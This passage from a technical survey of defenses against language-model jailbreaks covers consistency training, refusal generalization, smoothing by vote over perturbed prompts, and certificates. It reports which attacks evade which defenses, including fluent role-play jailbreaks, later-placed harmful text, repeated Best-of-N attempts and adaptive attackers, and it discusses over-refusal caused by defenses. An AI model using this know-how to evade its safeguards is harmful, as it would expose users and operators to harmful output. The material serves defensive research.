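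The choice of training method can also extend the effect of safety training deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared its staged method with standard direct preference optimization on 200 harmful replies. The staged method suppressed these replies about three times as strongly in total over the first 128 tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. According to the paper, this depth is why the model better resists attackers who supply the opening of a harmful answer. The 200 replies came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the effect could be weaker on other data.

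A model trained this way may start to answer a harmless question about a sensitive subject and then stop, so testers need to read whole replies to measure over-refusal. An attack adapted to this training would place harmful text later in the reply, as Lyu and colleagues did.

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses what the model has already learned instead of training it to recover. It inserts the markers that open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. As replies get longer, harmful ones become easier to distinguish from harmless ones at those markers. A program could use that signal to decide when to stop a reply.

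### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a changed prompt as it treats the original. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each plain harmful request with a "wrapped" version that put the same request inside a jailbreak. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

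They compared two methods. Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) records the model's reply to the plain request and fine-tunes the model to give that reply to the wrapped request. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on activations and minimizes the average of

‖a(wrapped) − a<sub>0</sub>(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here a is an activation in the model being trained, and a<sub>0</sub> is the matching activation in the original model.

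The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and how often the models answered harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

| Model | Attack success: before | ACT | BCT | Harmless answered: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
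| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT protected every model better than ACT did, but it also caused more over-refusal. The effect was largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answer rate fell by 25 percentage points on the harmless prompts in the table and from 89.5% to 77.9% on safe questions from XSTest. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this loss to how they chose the final settings, and they expect that adding harmless examples to training would fix it. Wu and colleagues' experiment with generated harmless prompts, described earlier, supports that expectation.

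ACT seemed to have little downside, although Gemini's XSTest rate fell to 81.4% with it. The over-refusal tests had only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The automatic judge is another source of error. The researchers agreed with its over-refusal labels on 79% of 104 replies chosen because they were hard to judge.

The two methods change the model in different ways. In a related experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B not to defer to users' wrong opinions, BCT pushed the model's activations for the two prompts further apart even as its replies became more alike. Similar replies are therefore poor evidence that a model represents two prompts the same way.

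Irpan and colleagues tested jailbreaks both seen and unseen in training, but no attack that adapts to the trained model. They also point out that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, because a model that complies with the plain harmful request learns to comply with every variant. The filter that removes such pairs is therefore essential.

### Training on the model's own replies

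BCT fixes its target replies before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this makes models memorize the training prompts. In their version, OPCT, the model learns from its own current replies:

1. The model being trained, called the student, replies to the wrapped request.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply.
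3. Training reduces the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token.

For a reply token y<sub>t</sub>, the difference is

log p<sub>student</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | wrapped request, earlier tokens) − log p<sub>teacher</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | plain request, earlier tokens).

Suppose the student begins to comply with a token that it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.001. The difference in log probability is ln(600) ≈ 6.4, so training makes that token much less likely. If the student had begun to refuse with a token that it gave 0.4 and the teacher gave 0.99, the difference would be about −0.9 and training would make the token more likely.

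The training signal may weaken once the student has begun a harmful reply. The teacher's predictions depend on the student's earlier tokens, and a harmful opening can lead even a safety-trained model to continue. OPCT may therefore mainly affect how the student begins its replies, as ordinary safety training does, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

Training used 100 HarmBench requests and testing used another 100, each with a jailbreak that relies on role-play or an invented scenario. Each defended model then faced its own attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained against that model. The attacker trained on 15 of the test requests and attacked 83 others, with eight sessions of up to five attempts per request. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

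| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: before | BCT | OPCT | Trained attacker: before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BCT and OPCT differ little against the fixed jailbreaks, but BCT does worse against the trained attacker. How much worse is uncertain, because the main text gives BCT's figures for the two Qwen models as 12% and 4%, while the detailed results give 16.9% and 12.0%. OPCT's figures are the same in both places. Zero successes in 83 requests is compatible with a success rate of up to 4.4%.

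This is the best test of an adapted attack in the section, but the attacker learned from examples in the same role-play style as the training data. The researchers did not test GCG, character edits or a supplied opening.

Capabilities declined more than the paper's title suggests. The next table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MATH-500, and the share of IFEval prompts whose instructions the model followed.

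| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
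| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT did less damage than BCT overall, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 20 points on both science and math. The gpt-oss-20b model trained with BCT had largely stopped working. Its perfect record against the attacker is therefore weak evidence about its refusals, because a model that can no longer do math is also unlikely to write useful harmful instructions.

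Han and colleagues mention that BCT caused much more over-refusal in gpt-oss-20b, but they give no over-refusal rates for the models trained against jailbreaks. This is a serious gap, because a model that refused everything would also score 0% for attack success. OPCT took about 16 hours for the three models, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT.

### How far a learned refusal spreads

All these methods train on a limited set of prompts, so their value depends on how well the effect generalizes to other prompts. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured this by fine-tuning three models on 47 jailbreak prompts, showing each prompt about 34 times, and then testing them on 2,999 others. For every test prompt, they calculated the distance from its internal representation to that of the nearest training prompt. Each model replied ten times to each prompt at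 temperature 0.7, and another model judged the replies.

The table shows average refusal rates before and after training, then the rates that a fitted curve gives for the nearest and farthest prompts.

| Model | Before | After | Nearest prompts, after | Farthest prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

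After training, Llama and Qwen refused the prompts farthest from the training set about as rarely as they had refused the average prompt before training. Mistral's training generalized better, and it refused even the farthest prompts far more often than it had refused the average prompt before. The overall averages overstate the improvement for all three models, because the researchers chose about 87% of the test prompts to be close to the training set.

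How steeply the refusal rate falls with distance also depends on how distance is defined. The figures above use the measure that showed the strongest effect. With a simple average of the last layer's activations, Llama's rate fell from 93% to 52% and Mistral's from 86% to 58%. The curves show refusal rates after training, not how much training changed them, so some of the slope could come from differences that existed before training. Distance likely matters, since the pattern appeared in all three models with all three measures, but there is no single radius within which training works.

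The side effects looked small. Accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by at most 2 points, and the models refused at most one of 30 harmless requests. None of those requests resembled a jailbreak, so this was a lenient test of over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues also model testing as a game between an evaluator, who sends new prompts, and a trainer, who fine-tunes on them. Training on a prompt covers everything within a distance ε of it. In their simplest example, the evaluator has five prompts spaced evenly around a circle and reveals one per round. The trainer can also make one new example per round by shifting an old one by thirds of the circle. Shifting a prompt by 1/3 of the circle puts it 1/15 short of the nearest evaluator prompt, which is 2/5 of the circle from the original. If ε is below 1/15, the shifted examples don't cover any of the evaluator's other prompts, so the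 trainer has to train on all five, one per round. If ε is slightly above 1/15, the trainer covers all five after three rounds.

The circle example shows why a model can pass every test its developers have seen and still fail on the next one. However, real prompts don't lie on a circle, and the experiments used a fixed set of prompts rather than an evaluator who adapted to the model's responses. The finding is fairly encouraging for typos, since a misspelled request probably stays close to the original. Resistance to role-play jailbreaks is weaker evidence that a model will resist a very different style of attack.

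### Rounding noise

None of these studies trained a model to withstand rounding noise or counted how often changing the batch flipped a model's refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues trained with 4-bit weights, but only to save memory, and the PrecisionDiff results gave no good evidence that training with 4-bit weights makes refusals more stable.

Adversarial training should still help refusals of harmful prompts withstand rounding error. The smallest radius Xhonneux and colleagues used was 5% of a typical vector's length, which is more than ten times the largest change from rounding a token vector to BF16. A refusal that holds under the worst change of that size should have a margin well above ordinary rounding error. Later layers also add rounding errors, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

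Consistency training would need a different design to protect refusals against rounding. Suppose refusing and complying are equally likely, and a change of batch shifts the difference between their logits by 0.01. The probability of refusing moves from 0.5 to 0.5025, and the KL divergence between the two runs is about 0.00001. A loss based on that divergence would hardly change the weights, even though the top token has flipped. A typo that lowered the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.5 would give a divergence of about 0.64, roughly 50,000 times as large. To protect against rounding, training has to push the difference between the logits away from zero in the right direction.

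Moving the boundary away from harmful prompts may also bring it closer to harmless ones, a side effect that Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't quantify. A direct test would be to run both kinds of prompt alone and in batches, before and after training, and count the flips for each kind.

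## Voting over perturbed copies of a prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can run several randomly altered copies of each prompt and follow the majority of the replies. This method, called smoothing, comes from image classification, where a program adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common label. It should stop a jailbreak that depends on exact wording, because the model will refuse most of the altered copies.

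### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing to jailbreaks. Their program works as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the user's prompt, often 10, and changes a fixed share of the characters in each, such as 10%. It can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous stretch or insert extra characters.
2. The model replies to every copy.
3. A judge program labels each reply as harmful or not.
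4. If more than half of the replies are harmful, the program returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the other replies. With 10 copies, a harmful answer needs six votes, so a tie counts against the attacker.

The suffixes that GCG's gradient search finds are sensitive to small changes, and SmoothLLM exploits this. The suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With random character replacements and more than six copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%.

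To calculate how well the vote should work, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails once at least k of its characters have changed and works otherwise. If α is the chance that an altered copy no longer gets a harmful reply, the vote blocks the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) α<sup>t</sup> (1 − α)<sup>N−t</sup>,

where the sum runs over every whole number t from N/2 to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

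The average prompt in the Llama 2 tests had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If it takes at least eight changes in the suffix to break the attack (k = 8), about 78% of copies have enough, and a vote over ten copies blocks the attack about 99% of the time.

### The arithmetic of ten copies

The same calculation works for any prompt if each copy has the same, independent chance of compliance.

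| Chance that one copy gets compliance | Chance that at least 6 of 10 do | Chance that at least 1 of 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |

Voting amplifies the majority response among a prompt's perturbed copies. If each copy has a 20% chance of compliance, the vote nearly always produces a refusal. If each has an 80% chance, the vote is more likely to produce compliance than a single run is. At 50%, the outcome stays uncertain, with a 38% chance of compliance.

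The last column gives the success rate of an attacker who sends ten variants to an undefended model and needs only one to succeed. If each variant has a 0.2 chance of getting a harmful reply, this attacker succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single attempt against the vote. An attacker who made 100 attempts against the vote, with new random edits each time, would succeed at least once in about 47% of cases. None of the smoothing studies described here tested a Best-of-N attack.

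### Jailbreaks that survive the edits

Real suffixes don't stop working at a sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG suffixes still worked on Llama 2 after k of their characters had changed. For random replacements, the success rate was about

0.292e<sup>−0.376k</sup> + 0.013.

The suffix's success rate falls to 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. The guarantee therefore assumes only that a suffix with at least k changes works at most a small share ε of the time, which lowers the guaranteed value of α.

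Their estimate of ε is an average over many suffixes, so it doesn't guarantee much about any one of them. If every suffix survives 5% of its edits, the average is 5% and a vote over ten copies stops practically all the suffixes. The average is also 5% if one suffix in 20 survives every edit and the rest survive none, but then voting never stops that one. Heverin's finding that escapes cluster in a few requests suggests that such differences matter.

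Fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, are harder to stop this way because a few wrong letters don't change what they ask for. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested 100 of these prompts on six recent open models. With no defense, four models refused every prompt, Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%. SmoothLLM raised the average compliance rate from 13.3% to 15.2%. Granite's rate fell to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance, but Phi-4's rose to 38%.

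Pratap and colleagues suggest that Phi-4's refusals were close to the boundary and that the random characters pushed them across. This would fit the earlier finding that random edits alone can break refusals, and a vote would then reinforce the damage. But they didn't measure how close any refusals were to the boundary. The evidence for the rise is also modest, with a p-value of about 0.03 in a study that compared 30 model-defense pairs.

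### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change of a certain kind and size can alter a program's verdict. SmoothLLM's formula gives a guarantee only for attacks that behave as assumed. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is.

Erase-and-check uses a safety filter, a separate program that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. Erase-and-check labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version, rather than taking a majority vote.

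Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and d is at least 20. One of the shortened versions is then the original request. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check also flags the attacked prompt, whatever the 20 tokens are. Its accuracy on attacked prompts is therefore at least as high as the filter's accuracy on the same requests without an attack.

The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter recognizes. Llama 2, used as a filter, recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests. A small classifier, DistilBERT, recognized all 120 in its test, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

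Kumar and colleagues also cover a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, and single tokens scattered through it. Scattered tokens take much longer to check because the program has to try every combination. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for up to six scattered ones.

In all three versions, the proof covers only added tokens. If an attacker paraphrases the request or misspells even one word, erasing tokens can't restore the original, so the proof doesn't apply, though the filter may still recognize the new wording.

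Pratap and colleagues found the same average success rate of 13.16% whether erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. This would be expected if the harmful meaning is spread throughout the prompt. But they also count 91 successful jailbreaks for which every shortened version was unsafe. The published method blocks a prompt if even one version is unsafe, so it is unclear how closely their test followed that method.

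A more ambitious certificate would cover replaced tokens as well as added ones. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random share of the user's tokens in each copy, take a majority vote, and fine-tune the model to handle the missing tokens. When each copy kept 70% of the tokens, GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report that this setting is certified against changes to about 15 tokens on average.

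That certificate can't be right. If an attacker changes one token, the changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complies with all of those copies, the attacker wins the vote, so the method can't guarantee the result against even a single change. The mistake is in the theorem, which states that the winning label must lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that contain no changed token. The proof requires a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't be greater than 1.

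Cheng and colleagues also report two very different accuracies on general-knowledge questions for the same setting, 94.1% and 67.9%, which is a reason for some caution about their measured attack rates too.

### Repairing the copies before the vote

Random typos make every prompt harder for the model, including harmless ones. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces them with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called DR-Smoothing, which adds random errors to each copy and then repairs the copy with a rewrite. If the model complies with most copies, it answers the original prompt.

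The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, and its last column gives accuracy on IFEval's formatting instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo combines several jailbreak strategies. In the adapted test, PAIR attacked the defended model directly. For the last two defenses, a small trained network chose the rewrites.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR, adapted | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
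| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | not applicable | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 6% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 16% | 56.2% |
| DR-Smoothing | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

DR-Smoothing kept most of the model's accuracy, while SmoothLLM lost about half. DR-Smoothing still let through 38% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks. Erase-and-check did better against both fluent attacks but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. A harmful request remains harmful when a rewrite preserves its meaning, and Pratap and colleagues found no benefit from voting over rewrites of their fluent prompts, where the average attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.0%.

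The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a condition on single copies. To block an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that each copy gets a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this gives α ≥ 0.89. Lin, Niu and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact formula shows that α = 0.70 is enough. These are the refusal rates the vote needs, and the copies of a new jailbreak may not reach them.

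### Computation and answer quality

Running ten copies takes about ten times the computation of running one. DR-Smoothing took 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 seconds with two and 7.7 seconds with ten. Against GCG on Llama 2, two copies worked nearly as well as ten, cutting the attack's success rate from 49.4% to 1% or less. With two copies, the model answers only if it complies with both, so a prompt with a 60% chance of compliance per copy gets an answer only 36% of the time.

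Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to build one suffix, while their defense needs at most about 20 per prompt. But an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the operator has to run the extra copies on every request.

SmoothLLM loses quality mainly because it returns a reply to a damaged prompt. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the original prompt and loses no accuracy on instructions. As written, however, the variant answers the original prompt whenever any copy gets a harmless reply, which would let through jailbreaks that the copies had defeated.

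Voting only on the opening of the reply takes less computation. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add random noise to the vectors that represent the user's tokens. Ten noisy copies vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, and the model then continues normally from the original prompt. A 300-token reply takes 480 token computations this way, compared with 3,000 for ten full replies, although the model still has to process all ten noisy prompts.

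On Vicuna-13B, the strongest noise the paper highlights cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 94% to 2% and that of the PAIR attack from 84% to 30%. SmoothLLM cut them to 7% and 66%. The noise also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with reference answers, from 61.5% to 50.3%, while SmoothLLM lowered it to 27.8%. Like PrecisionDiff, the noise method would need changes for models that reason before answering.

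These quality tests mostly use ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. Under SmoothLLM's tie rule, a harmless request would be refused 62% of the time if each of its copies had a 50% chance of being refused.

### Whether voting removes rounding flips

None of these studies tested voting against rounding noise, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the program makes the same ten edited copies every time, and a change of batch flips each copy's decision 1% of the time. One flip changes the vote only if exactly five of the other nine copies comply. If each copy has a 0.2 chance of complying, the vote would change about 0.17% of the time, compared with 1% for a single run. If each copy is equally likely to comply or refuse, the vote would change about 2.5% of the time, so voting would make rounding flips more common for such prompts.

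SmoothLLM makes new random edits to the prompt for each request, which adds far more variation than floating-point rounding does. With ten edited copies per vote, two votes on the same prompt would disagree about 1.3% of the time if the model had a 0.2 chance of complying with each copy, and 47% of the time if that chance were 0.5. A prompt that always got the same reply under greedy decoding could then be refused in one vote and answered in the next.

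An operator who mainly wants repeatable refusals is better off with batch-invariant code than with voting. Batch-invariant code took at most 56% more time in the SGLang tests described earlier, whereas running ten copies takes about 900% more. An operator who also wants voting can use the same random edits each time a prompt is submitted and run the copies with batch-invariant code.

Rounding can also invalidate certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied classifiers with a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input should alter the label. They exploited rounding errors to find changes within the computed radius that did alter the label, succeeding in over half of their attempts on random linear classifiers and up to 15% on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*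 (2022) constructs a classifier for which smoothing itself gives wrong certificates, and proposes a correction.

Erase-and-check counts tokens instead of computing a radius, so these attacks don't apply to it directly. But its guarantee for a single prompt assumes that the filter always gives the original request the same label. If the filter's scores for the two labels are nearly equal, it could flag the request in one batch and pass it in another, so the filter also needs repeatable arithmetic.
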